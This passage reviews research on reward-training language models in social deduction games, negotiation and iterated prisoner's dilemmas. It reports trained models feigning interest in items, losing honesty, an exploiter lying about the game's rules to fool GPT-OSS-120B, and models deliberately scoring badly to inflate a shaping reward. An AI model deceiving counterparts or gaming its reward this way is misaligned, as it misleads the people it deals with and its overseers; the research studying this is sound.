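*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards for winning in six games. The model controlled one player, and fixed pretrained models controlled the rest. The average reward (here, the win rate) was unstable. In Werewolf it peaked at 0.88 and ended at 0.38. In Avalon it rose from 0.23 to 0.39, but averaged only 0.25 over the run. In Secret Hitler, where votes and policies give clearer evidence of who is on which side, it ended at 0.63. The model showed little or no lasting improvement in the other three games.

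The same reward did produce steady progress when the model always played the Assassin in Avalon. The Assassin can win by naming Merlin, so the result depends heavily on one decision. As training went on, the model wrote less and less, often just agreeing with the others until it was time to guess.

The team then rewarded specific skills. In the reading tasks, the model had to work out hidden roles or teams from a record of the game. In vote steering, it played the Minion in One Night Werewolf, a role on the werewolf's side, and earned rewards for turning votes against an innocent player. In team approval, the other players in Avalon voted before and after seeing the model's message, so the reward could include the change. These are the gains during training, in percentage points:

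| Model | Reading, Avalon | Reading, Werewolf | Vote steering | Team approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23 | 19 | 11.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 11 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 11 | 21 | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-7B | no completed run | 9 | 28.7 | 16.3 |

Reading other players improved in every completed run. Steering votes was less reliable, perhaps because the model had to choose a plausible victim as well as persuade the others.

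Finally, the team trained one model to play every member of a side, rewarding it for reading, influence and useful events such as eliminating a werewolf, but not for winning. The win rate still rose from about 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to 65–75% in Avalon. In 100 games against each of nine werewolf models, the trained villagers won between 72% (against Kimi-K2.5) and 96% (against Qwen3-4B).

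The new rewards may not be the only reason the successful runs worked, because those runs also trained a whole side together, while the unstable runs trained one player in changing roles. Eliminating a werewolf is also so close to winning that rewarding it may account for much of the gain.

The opponents are a bigger limitation. The nine werewolf models came from several families, but unlike the imposters in Among Us, none of them learned to counter the villagers. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that two sides learning at once could escalate or cycle through the same strategies.

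The team also collected blinded ratings of complete games on a five-point scale. The average rating for overall value rose from 1.43 to 2.52. The average for human-like play rose less, from 1.64 to 2.00, and that rise could be due to chance. The paper describes the raters as invited human participants, but some of the ratings probably came from a language model, because one of the paper's checks excludes games in which an opponent came from the "evaluator model family".

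Like the trained villagers, the silent crewmates at first had high win rates when playing with copies of themselves against opponents that didn't adapt. The trained villagers do talk, and the raters thought they coordinated better than the untrained ones, but they could still be relying on habits that only copies of the same model understand. In the reported tests, the trained model always controlled the entire village, so no villager had to work with a player that wasn't a copy of itself.

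## What does training on negotiation teach?

A negotiator can raise its own score by creating value or by taking a larger share of the existing value. It creates value when it closes a deal that would otherwise have failed, or trades things that the two sides value differently. Training on the negotiator's own score rewards both equally. To tell which one a model has learned, we need to know how the other side's score changed and whether the other side was learning too.

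### One game, three objectives

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, and all the items together are worth at most 10 points to either player. The players chat freely, then each enters the split they think they agreed on. If the entries don't match, both score 0.

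Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, turned this into a family of games by changing the reward:

$$R_1=X+\lambda Y,\qquad R_2=Y+\lambda X$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the points that players 1 and 2 get from their items. The game is mixed-motive when $\lambda=0$, fully cooperative when $\lambda=1$, and zero-sum when $\lambda=-1$.

Suppose there are four books, two hats and a ball. Player 1 values each hat at 5 and the rest at 0. Player 2 values each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2. If player 2 gets the books and the ball, only the hats are in dispute. These are the rewards for players 1 and 2:

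| Result | Mixed ($\lambda=0$) | Cooperative ($\lambda=1$) | Competitive ($\lambda=-1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 gets both hats | 10 and 6 | 16 and 16 | 4 and −4 |
| One hat each | 5 and 8 | 13 and 13 | −3 and 3 |
| No deal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

In the mixed game, the players disagree about the hats, but both would rather take either deal than have none. In the cooperative game, they agree on everything. In the competitive game, whoever gets the lower score would have done better without a deal, so two perfect players have nothing to gain from talking.

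### The first trained negotiators

The item values above come from a real conversation in the 2017 study. The agent, in player 1's position, asked a person for everything except the ball. It then gave up the books, which were worthless to it, and got both hats. Nobody had programmed it to feign interest in the books. The deal produced the highest possible total, 16 points. But the pretence made giving up the books look like a concession, and the person didn't ask for a hat in return.

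Lewis and colleagues first trained small networks to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then used reinforcement learning to raise one agent's score. They froze its partner because updating both agents made them drift away from human language. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score from 5.4 to 7.1, and most of this gain came from the partner, whose average fell from 5.5 to 4.2.

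People were less accommodating than the frozen partner. They reached a deal with the imitation agent in 76.5% of games, but with the reinforcement-learning agent in only 67.3%. The agent's average score fell from 4.7 to 4.3, and the person's from 5.8 to 5.0. The goal-driven agents tended to repeat the same demand in new words, which worked on the frozen partner but made people walk away.

Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, did not change the models' weights. Two language models haggled over a balloon priced between $10 and $20. A third model, the critic, then wrote three suggestions for one of the players, which were included in that player's prompt in the next round. With Claude v1.3 as the seller, the average price rose from $15.40 to $16.98 after one round of feedback.

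Despite the paper's title, only one player improved. Its rival was always GPT-3.5, with no memory of earlier rounds. Since the players negotiated only the price, every extra dollar for the seller came from the buyer. As sellers pushed for higher prices over several rounds, they closed fewer deals, so the total value fell.

### Learning to finish a deal

Liao and colleagues let both sides learn. They started from GPT-3.5, gave it the rules but no example games, and had it play 500 games against itself per round. They kept the records of players who scored above average, fine-tuned the model to imitate them, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. They also paid people to play against the models. These are the average scores:

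| Objective | Self-play, before | Self-play, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (maximum 19) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Mixed (maximum 10) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

Scores in self-play rose 17-fold in the cooperative game and 14-fold in the mixed game. With people, they rose 2.5-fold and 6-fold, respectively. The trained model also outscored GPT-4, which did not receive this training and averaged 8.8 and 4.3 when playing itself.

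The multiples are so large because GPT-3.5 started near zero. Before training, it reached a valid deal with itself in 6.8% of games, and it often failed because it invented items or lost track of its own item values. After ten rounds of training, it reached a deal in 91.0% of cooperative games and 96.4% of mixed games. With people, the rate rose from 32.7% to 64.0% in the cooperative game and from 13.3% to 76.5% in the mixed game.

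Dividing the average score by the share of games that ended in a deal gives the average value of a deal. In mixed self-play, a deal was worth about 6 points to each player both before and after training, so nearly all the gain came from completing more deals. In cooperative self-play, the value of a deal rose from about 10 points to about 13, so better deals account for roughly a quarter of the gain. These estimates are rough because the untrained model completed few deals.

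In the mixed game, there was no sign that training made the model bargain better with people. Once Liao and colleagues excluded games without a deal, the correlation between training rounds and scores was −0.04. The model had created joint value only by reaching deals in games that would previously have left both players with nothing.

Most of the improvement here also came from imitation. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 300 games between people raised its mixed self-play score from 0.4 to 5.3, and two rounds of self-play then raised it to 6.2. Against people, its score rose from 0.7 to 4.8 and then to 5.7.

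Unlike the 2017 agents, these models seemed to become more honest. GPT-4 checked their messages for false statements about item values, impossible proposals and proposals that contradicted the discussion. The share of messages with such a problem fell from 27% to 6% in the mixed game. But this measure counts lies and mistakes together, and the model was making far fewer mistakes. It would also miss a player who asks for worthless books without saying what they are worth.

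### A private convention in the competitive game

In the competitive game, the average score in self-play is always zero, so it can't show progress. Liao and colleagues instead tested the model from each training round in 100 games against GPT-4 and found no improvement. In early trials with people, about 95% of games ended without a deal.

The model had learned to enter the items that the *other* player should receive. When both players do this, their entries still add up to the full set, so the deal is valid, but when only one does, both enter the same items and the deal fails. Like the silent crewmates in Among Us, the model had learned a convention that worked only with copies of itself.

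Liao and colleagues blame the shortage of games with a positive score, which left few examples to learn from. To get more, they also kept deals in which both players scored zero. The objective may also have contributed, since a player who is behind has no reason to complete a deal.

### Training a buyer against a frozen seller

By 2026, researchers were training negotiators with verifiable rewards, which a program calculates from the result without asking a judge. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to buy 802 products listed on Amazon. A frozen copy of the same model played the seller, and a program blocked any sale below cost. The buyer's reward for a deal was

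$$R=\frac{B-P}{|B-C|}.$$

Here $B$ is the buyer's budget, $C$ the seller's cost and $P$ the price. Neither side knows the other's limit. Walking away earns 0, which is the best result when the cost exceeds the budget. Offering more than the budget or breaking the format earns −1.

In one test, the buyer had $56 to spend on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and then paid the full $56, for a reward of 0. The trained buyer opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then to $30, and claimed it could go no higher. The seller accepted, so the reward was $26/32.76$, or 0.79. The seller's profit fell from $32.76 to $6.76. The combined gain was $32.76 in both cases, so the buyer's entire improvement came from the seller's profit.

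The buyer's tactics changed several times during training. In the first 12 updates it learned to open with very low offers. By update 20 its offers were so low that many sellers walked away. It then made more reasonable offers until about update 30, after which it lowered them again while still closing about 90% of possible deals. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to growing skill at persuasion. The buyer may also have learned how this particular seller gives in.

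They compared the trained buyer with GPT-5.4, using its high reasoning setting, against five sellers. Three were the training seller with an added instruction to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer:

| Seller | Trained buyer: reward | Trained buyer: deals | GPT-5.4 buyer: reward | GPT-5.4 buyer: deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seller | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.402 | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 75.0% | 0.182 | 91.4% |
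| Begging | 0.695 | 76.6% | 0.380 | 89.3% |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 73.2% | 0.227 | 63.7% |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | 40.0% | 0.026 | 6.6% |

Another table in the paper gives GPT-5.4 lower rewards, 0.126 against the insulting seller and −0.001 against the unyielding one. The trained buyer outperformed GPT-5.4 by either set of figures. It also outperformed much larger open models, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, which has a trillion parameters and earned 0.342 against the training seller.

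The deal rates help show where the trained buyer's extra reward came from. Against the training seller, it closed as many deals as the GPT-5.4 buyer but kept more of the money. Against the GPT-5.4 seller and the begging seller, it earned more but closed fewer deals, so some of the possible value was lost. It closed more deals than the GPT-5.4 buyer only against the insulting and unyielding sellers, and those extra deals benefit both sides.

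The trained buyer closed more deals than its untrained version, which closed 73.4% against the seller used in training. But the seller's average share of the available surplus, the gap between the buyer's budget and the seller's cost, fell from roughly 56% to 15%. None of these sellers was being trained, so they could not adapt to the buyer.

### More terms, more buyers

When only the price is negotiable, closing the deal is the only way to create value. When a contract has several terms, the parties can also create value by trading one term for another. For example, a seller who cares little about the delivery date can accept the buyer's preferred date in return for a longer contract.

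In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers, negotiating contracts with 7 to 10 terms against frozen GPT buyers. The reward for a deal was the seller's own utility on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of whether the seller gained from a trade that helped both sides or a concession that hurt the buyer. When all four models were trained at the same learning rate, the average gain against two unfamiliar buyers grew from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest. Tripling the learning rate gave the second-smallest model a gain of 0.089, so size was not the only factor limiting improvement.

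Before training, sellers rarely named any terms in their first message. After training at the higher rate, the two larger models usually named more than six, and their opening packages would have been worth about 0.75 to them. The final deals were worth only about 0.13 less. This looks more like anchoring, in which a first offer pulls the final deal towards it, than a search for trades that suit both sides. Tabacof and Joglekar chose this measure after seeing the results, and they can't tell whether the openings caused the gains.

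One small model, trained at ten times the original rate, improved mainly against the test buyer from the same model family as its training buyers. Its average score alone would not have shown this.

A seller with several possible buyers can also create value by choosing the one who values the item most. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu (2026) trained a seller with a limited number of turns to divide among buyers. The seller learned to open with a high price and to look for buyers who would pay more. If an item costs the seller $20, selling it to someone who values it at $80 instead of $50 raises the surplus from $30 to $60. Opening high affects only how the buyer and seller divide that surplus.

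### Counting wins

Some projects score negotiations by who gets more, as in the trading game used to test DEPT. *ARIA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 self-play games per round. It groups messages that have similar meanings and follow similar conversations, then gives each message its group's average reward. If three offers in a group earned 1, 0 and 1, each would count as 0.67. This makes the updates less noisy, because two offers with the same purpose no longer get opposite rewards by luck.

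After three rounds of training, the model's win rate against fixed GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 opponents rose from 29.3% to 58.0% at dividing a sum of money, and from 38.3% to 48.8% at negotiating a price. A win means getting more than the opponent, so the win rates don't measure whether the model created any value. In the first game, for example, the money loses value with each round of delay, so a late deal worth $30 to the model and $20 to its opponent is a win, while an immediate deal worth $50 to each is not.

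### When the other side learns too

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) compares training one side of a negotiation with training both. A buyer and a seller, both played by Qwen3-8B, exchange messages and name prices at the same time for up to six rounds. Once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's price, they trade at the midpoint. The item is always worth more to the buyer than to the seller, so every failed deal wastes value.

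Training only the buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the available surplus. Training only the seller raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training algorithm. In the second case, the average price was higher than the item was worth to the buyer, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

Honesty also fell, although nothing in the reward favoured deception and a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. On a 0-to-4 scale, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained buyer's honesty score fell by 0.35 and the trained seller's by up to 0.72. Scores from a second judge model also fell.

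When the team removed the messages and left only the prices, a trained buyer's advantage fell from about 22% of the surplus to 1%, which supports the idea that buyers learn to persuade. A trained seller kept its price advantage without messages, but its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5%.

When one model learned both roles by playing itself, with each role rewarded only for its own profit, prices moved in the seller's favour and fewer deals closed. In games where one side knew more than the other, the two roles together earned less than two untrained copies did, by up to 14% of the available surplus. In one such condition, the seller gained 15% of the surplus and the buyer lost 22%, so about 7% was lost to failed deals.

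## Does reward training make models defect, and can it be prevented?

When a buyer and a seller learned by negotiating with each other, each pursued its own profit and part of the value they could have shared went to waste. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game with this problem. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. These are the usual payoffs, with player 1's first:

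| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A selfish player therefore defects whatever the other does, and two selfish players get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

### Repeated play and tit-for-tat

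If the same two players meet again, each can reward or punish what the other did before. The best-known way to do this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If you defect once against tit-for-tat and then go back to cooperating, you gain 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and lose 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3). Defecting therefore lowers your expected total if the chance of another round is above two thirds. Two tit-for-tat players are then in equilibrium and cooperate throughout. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone.

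*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) notes that cooperation can be optimal for a patient player when the game continues indefinitely or for an unknown number of rounds. But if both players know the game has ten rounds, neither can punish a defection in the tenth, so both defect then. Their choices in round nine therefore can't affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

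The argument assumes that both players reason this way and expect each other to. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat for all ten rounds, always defecting earns 14 points, always cooperating earns 30, and defecting only in the last round earns 32.

Language models can produce strategies like tit-for-tat without any training on games. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated game, then turned those strategies into programs. Unless the prompt asked for aggression, most of the strategies opened by cooperating and then roughly followed tit-for-tat.

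### Why small independent learners defected

An agent that starts from random play does not reciprocate. Suppose its partner cooperates half the time, regardless of what has happened before. Cooperating then earns an average of 1.5 points a round and defecting earns 3, so training makes both agents more likely to defect. If both cooperate only 10% of the time, defecting still earns more, at 1.4 points compared with 0.3. Cooperating would earn more against a partner who reciprocates, but neither agent encounters one.

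In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 point a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Over 50 runs, the learners averaged −1.98 points a round. Each agent's updates did not account for how its own defections were teaching the other agent to defect.

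### Three games for language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, asked whether language models end up in the same place despite starting with human-like social habits. They built three two-player games and trained on ten rounds of each:

- The repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs above. The prompt never names the game, and it calls the two actions A and B, so that a model can't lean so easily on what people have written about it.
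- Split No-Comm, in which the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values.
- Trust-and-Split, in which they divide ten coins. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each sends one message before they propose a split. The game then reveals both hands and both proposals, so a liar can face punishment in the next round.

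In both splitting games the players propose at the same time how much to keep. If player $a$ asks for $p_a$ of the $q$ items and player $b$ asks for $p_b$, player $a$ gets

$$q_a=\frac{q\,p_a}{\max(q,\;p_a+p_b)}.$$

If both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five. Five coins are worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, and because the hands are random, each player averages 27.5 a round. If they give all ten coins to the player who values them more, that player gets 100 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 50 a round.

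The basic training method was self-play with a version of GRPO, in which each player's reward was its own payoff. An ordinary group baseline would need many fresh samples from every point in a conversation. Piche and colleagues instead ran $K$ complete games from the same random seed, which meant, for example, the same hands. They compared the return from round $t$ onwards with the average return from that round in the other games:

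$$A_t^{(k)}=G_t^{(k)}-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\neq k}G_t^{(m)}$$

Differences in the return then come from what the players did, and not from who drew the better hand.

### Greedy play in every game

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started with a higher average reward than mutual defection gives, but lost that advantage during training. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before they too became greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to ask for as much as possible of everything, including items they valued less than the other player did. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

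So the models' cooperative start, which Anwar and colleagues had thought might change where training leads, didn't protect them here.

The models may have defected because every game lasted ten rounds, since a known last round favours defection in theory. Piche and colleagues report in a footnote that random lengths made no difference, though they give no figures. Their proposed remedy also trained on ten rounds, and it produced cooperation. Always defecting is also such a poor reply to tit-for-tat, even over ten rounds, that the known ending can't be the whole explanation. A likelier explanation is that the models, like the small networks, rarely met a partner with whom cooperating scored better than defecting.

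Like training on games, ordinary post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and satisfy preferences, can reduce cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models before and after post-training. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of several social dilemmas. Letting them see the last forty rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after the later stage of preference or reward training.

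In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the base models cooperated about 54% of the time and the fully trained models about 10%. But 54% is close to what random choice between two options would give, and the base models' rate hardly changed when cooperation became less rewarding. So some of the drop may come from models starting to understand the payoffs.

### Why rewarding the total is not enough

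A trainer who controls both players can remove the dilemma by rewarding each for the sum of the two payoffs. In Trust-and-Split, models trained this way earned 49.9 each, almost the maximum. But against greedy models they earned 17.5, while the greedy models earned 50.6.

Even a perfectly consistent cooperator, which asks for ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing hand, would average only 25 against a player who always asks for ten. That player would average 52.5. The trained cooperators gave away even more.

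More training against greedy partners might not fix the problem, because the reward discourages retaliation. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector gives the two players a total of 5, while defecting in return gives them 2. A player who cares only about the total should cooperate whatever the other does, unless retaliating would change the other's later behaviour enough to make up for the loss.

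Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained with the same sum and called it a utilitarian reward. The resulting model cooperated regardless of what its opponent did. They also tried a rule-based, or deontological, reward, which penalises a model for defecting against a player who has just cooperated. The model can punish a defector by defecting in return without penalty, but this reward gives it no reason to. The paper also showed that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy.

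A comparison model trained on the game's own payoffs learned to defect even against tit-for-tat. This is surprising, since always defecting is a bad reply to tit-for-tat. It probably happened because training scored each move separately, so the punishment in the next round never counted against the defection that caused it. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) report in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that the standard software for PPO on language models handled only single responses, so they had to write their own version for repeated games.

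### LOLA: anticipating the other player's next step

Opponent shaping keeps each player's selfish reward and changes what the player takes into account. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea with a method called LOLA. Let $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ be player 1's expected return when the players have weights $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. An independent learner changes $\theta^1$ to increase this return as things stand. A LOLA learner increases the return it would get after player 2 has taken its own next learning step:

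$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2),\qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

For small steps this adds a second term to player 1's update:

$$\Delta\theta^1\;\propto\;\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

The factor $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ measures how a change in player 2's policy would affect player 1's return, and $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ measures how a change in player 1's policy would alter player 2's next learning step. If player 1 reciprocates, that step moves towards cooperation, which benefits player 1, so the term pushes player 1 to reciprocate.

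Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 a round, close to full cooperation, and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. An agent also gained by switching to LOLA on its own, averaging −1.28 against an independent learner, compared with about −1.99 when both learned independently.

*COLA* (2022) points out that each LOLA agent assumes the other is an independent learner, which is false when both use LOLA. LOLA is also impractical for a language model because its double derivative relates every weight of one player to every weight of the other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of weights.

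### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to shape an opponent without the double derivative. They assume that player 2 chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^2)$, where $Q^2$ is the return player 2 can expect after that action. That return depends on how player 1 responds later, so player 1 can encourage or discourage an action by treating player 2 well or badly afterwards.

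Player 1 wants player 2 to repeat actions that went well for player 1, meaning those that came with a positive advantage $A^1$. With a simplifying approximation, the extra gradient is

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t A^1_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s_t,b_t)\Big],$$

where $b_t$ is player 2's action and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes distant rounds count less. The remaining gradient, of $Q^2$, runs through player 1's later moves, and the ordinary policy-gradient formula can estimate it. Each later move gets credit equal to player 2's advantage at that time. Collecting everything that applies to player 1's move in round $t$ gives a new advantage to use in place of the old one:

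$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

The sum measures how well the interaction has gone for player 1 so far, with recent rounds counting most. The new term raises the probability of moves that help player 2 if the interaction has gone well, and of moves that hurt player 2 if it has gone badly.

Take $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the values Piche and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose player 1 cooperates in round 2. This has an advantage of −0.5 for player 1, because defecting would have paid more, and an advantage of 1.5 for player 2. Suppose first that player 2 cooperated in round 1, which gave player 1 an advantage of 2:

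$$A^*=-0.5+0.5\times0.9\times1.5\times(0.9\times2)=-0.5+1.215=0.715$$

If player 2 defected in round 1, giving player 1 an advantage of −2, the same calculation gives

$$A^*=-0.5-1.215=-1.715.$$

Training therefore makes cooperation more likely after cooperation and less likely after defection, which is how tit-for-tat behaves. In both cases, ordinary policy gradients would use −0.5 and make cooperation less likely.

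Small networks trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also proved that, under an assumption about how the opponent's weights relate to its actions, LOLA's extra term has a similar form, with products of the two players' advantages. They also showed that the new term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. The method can steer players away from permanent mutual defection during training, but permanent mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, so the term has no effect on a pair that has fully settled there.

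### How the shaped models played

Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and kept earlier versions of the model in a buffer of opponents. The model played its current self in half the games and an earlier version in the other half. Training changed only a small set of added weights, so storing many earlier versions took little space.

Payoffs are averages per round over eight runs. In Split No-Comm, "greedy" players always ask for everything, and "generous" players follow a fixed cooperative rule. In Trust-and-Split, greedy players are models trained on their own payoffs, and generous players are models trained on the total payoff. The figure of 127.5 follows from the rules of the game.

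| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Generous and generous | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Generous and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Shaped and shaped | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Shaped and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Shaped and generous | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

In Trust-and-Split, a shaped model playing against a greedy one scored only 1.3 points less than if it had been greedy itself, and two shaped models playing each other gained 14.1 points each. In one sample game, the shaped model's opponent claimed too many coins. The shaped model did the same in the next round, then went back to cooperating once the opponent did. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaped model lost to a constant defector only in the first round, when it had no earlier move to respond to.

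The last row of the table is less favorable to the shaped models, which took more than their share against a player who never retaliates, particularly in Split No-Comm. A strict tit-for-tat player wouldn't do this, but the models still have a selfish reward, and taking more increases it when the other player never punishes them.

The untrained model behaved similarly in the prisoner's dilemma when a prompt described tit-for-tat and insisted on it. The prompt didn't produce reliable cooperation in the two splitting games, where a model first has to work out what counts as cooperating.

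Piche and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time, with three runs of each version. These are the average payoffs in self-play:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer of earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

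Only the Advantage Alignment term mattered in every game. The buffer was essential in Split No-Comm and made little difference elsewhere. The group baseline was essential in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free conversation make the returns much noisier. In the bottom row, the selfish learners had a buffer and still became greedy, so the lack of one does not explain their greed in the earlier experiments.

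### Training an opponent to exploit the result

Piche and colleagues also trained exploiters, each rewarded only for its own payoff against one frozen model.

The first target was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the exploiter began to earn more while GPT-OSS-120B earned less, and the gap kept growing. The exploiter had learned to lie about the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and in a sample conversation its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and never mentioned possible deception. GPT-5 nano, also on low effort, accepted the same lie in a single run.

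Exploiters trained against the frozen shaped models found no such advantage and learned to cooperate, because cooperation earned them more than greed did.

The comparison is uneven, since the shaped models had trained on this game and GPT-OSS-120B had not. A greedy model would probably have resisted an exploiter too, because a player who always asks for all ten coins leaves little to take. The shaped models, however, resist exploitation while still offering a partner something worth having. The test also used only one way of training exploiters, and exploiters trained differently might find a weakness that these missed.

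### Unstable runs and missing information

Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, which is much closer to the maximum of 50 than the overall average of 41.6. Two runs also failed in Split No-Comm, and one was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma.

The cause seems to be partly technical. In the failed runs, the probabilities computed during training drifted away from those the model had used to generate its moves. This led to bad updates, and the models stopped following the required format. Olmo3 7B Instruct, a model from another family, did even worse. With the settings chosen for Qwen, all three of its runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed text. Piche and colleagues didn't tune the settings for Olmo3, so it's unclear how much tuning would help.

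The strength of the shaping term, $\beta$, also needs tuning. Models become greedy if it is too small, and the term can outweigh a model's own payoff if it is too large. Some models learned to increase the term by doing badly enough to make their own advantages negative, since two negative advantages have a positive product.

All the tests had two players, but the formula can be extended to more. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version that sums the advantages of all the other players.

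More fundamentally, the trainer must know the other agent's advantages, and therefore its rewards. The finished model doesn't need this information, so a developer who trains copies of one model together can use the method. Two companies whose agents learn from dealing with each other would have to share their rewards or estimate each other's.

### Shaping can also serve exploitation

Opponent shaping does not guarantee a fair result. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google, with a method called ShapeLLM. The shaper and an ordinary learner play five episodes of 20 rounds each. The learner updates its weights after each episode. The shaper updates only after all five, using its total reward, so its update reflects how its play changed the learner. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of each combination of moves.

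Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, earning 1.00 each per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper earned 3.96 and the remaining learner earned 0.10. The shaper first cooperated much less, then held its cooperation at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. By then the learner was doing much worse than if it had always defected, which would have earned it at least 1 per round. Giving an ordinary learner extra information about earlier moves didn't produce the same result, so the shaper's advantage didn't come simply from having more information.

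Garcia Segura and colleagues had to change the shaper's payoffs to get cooperation. When they made mutual cooperation its best outcome, the shaper earned 5.88 under the new payoffs and the learner earned 2.86, close to the 3 points for full cooperation. Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs worked less well, as the shaper cooperated but the learner defected.

ShapeLLM's results may differ from Advantage Alignment's mostly because of the opponent. ShapeLLM's shaper faced an ordinary learner whose behavior it could train. In Piche and colleagues' experiments with Advantage Alignment, the players shaped each other, and neither could keep the other cooperating without cooperating in return.

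### Cooperation from more varied opponents

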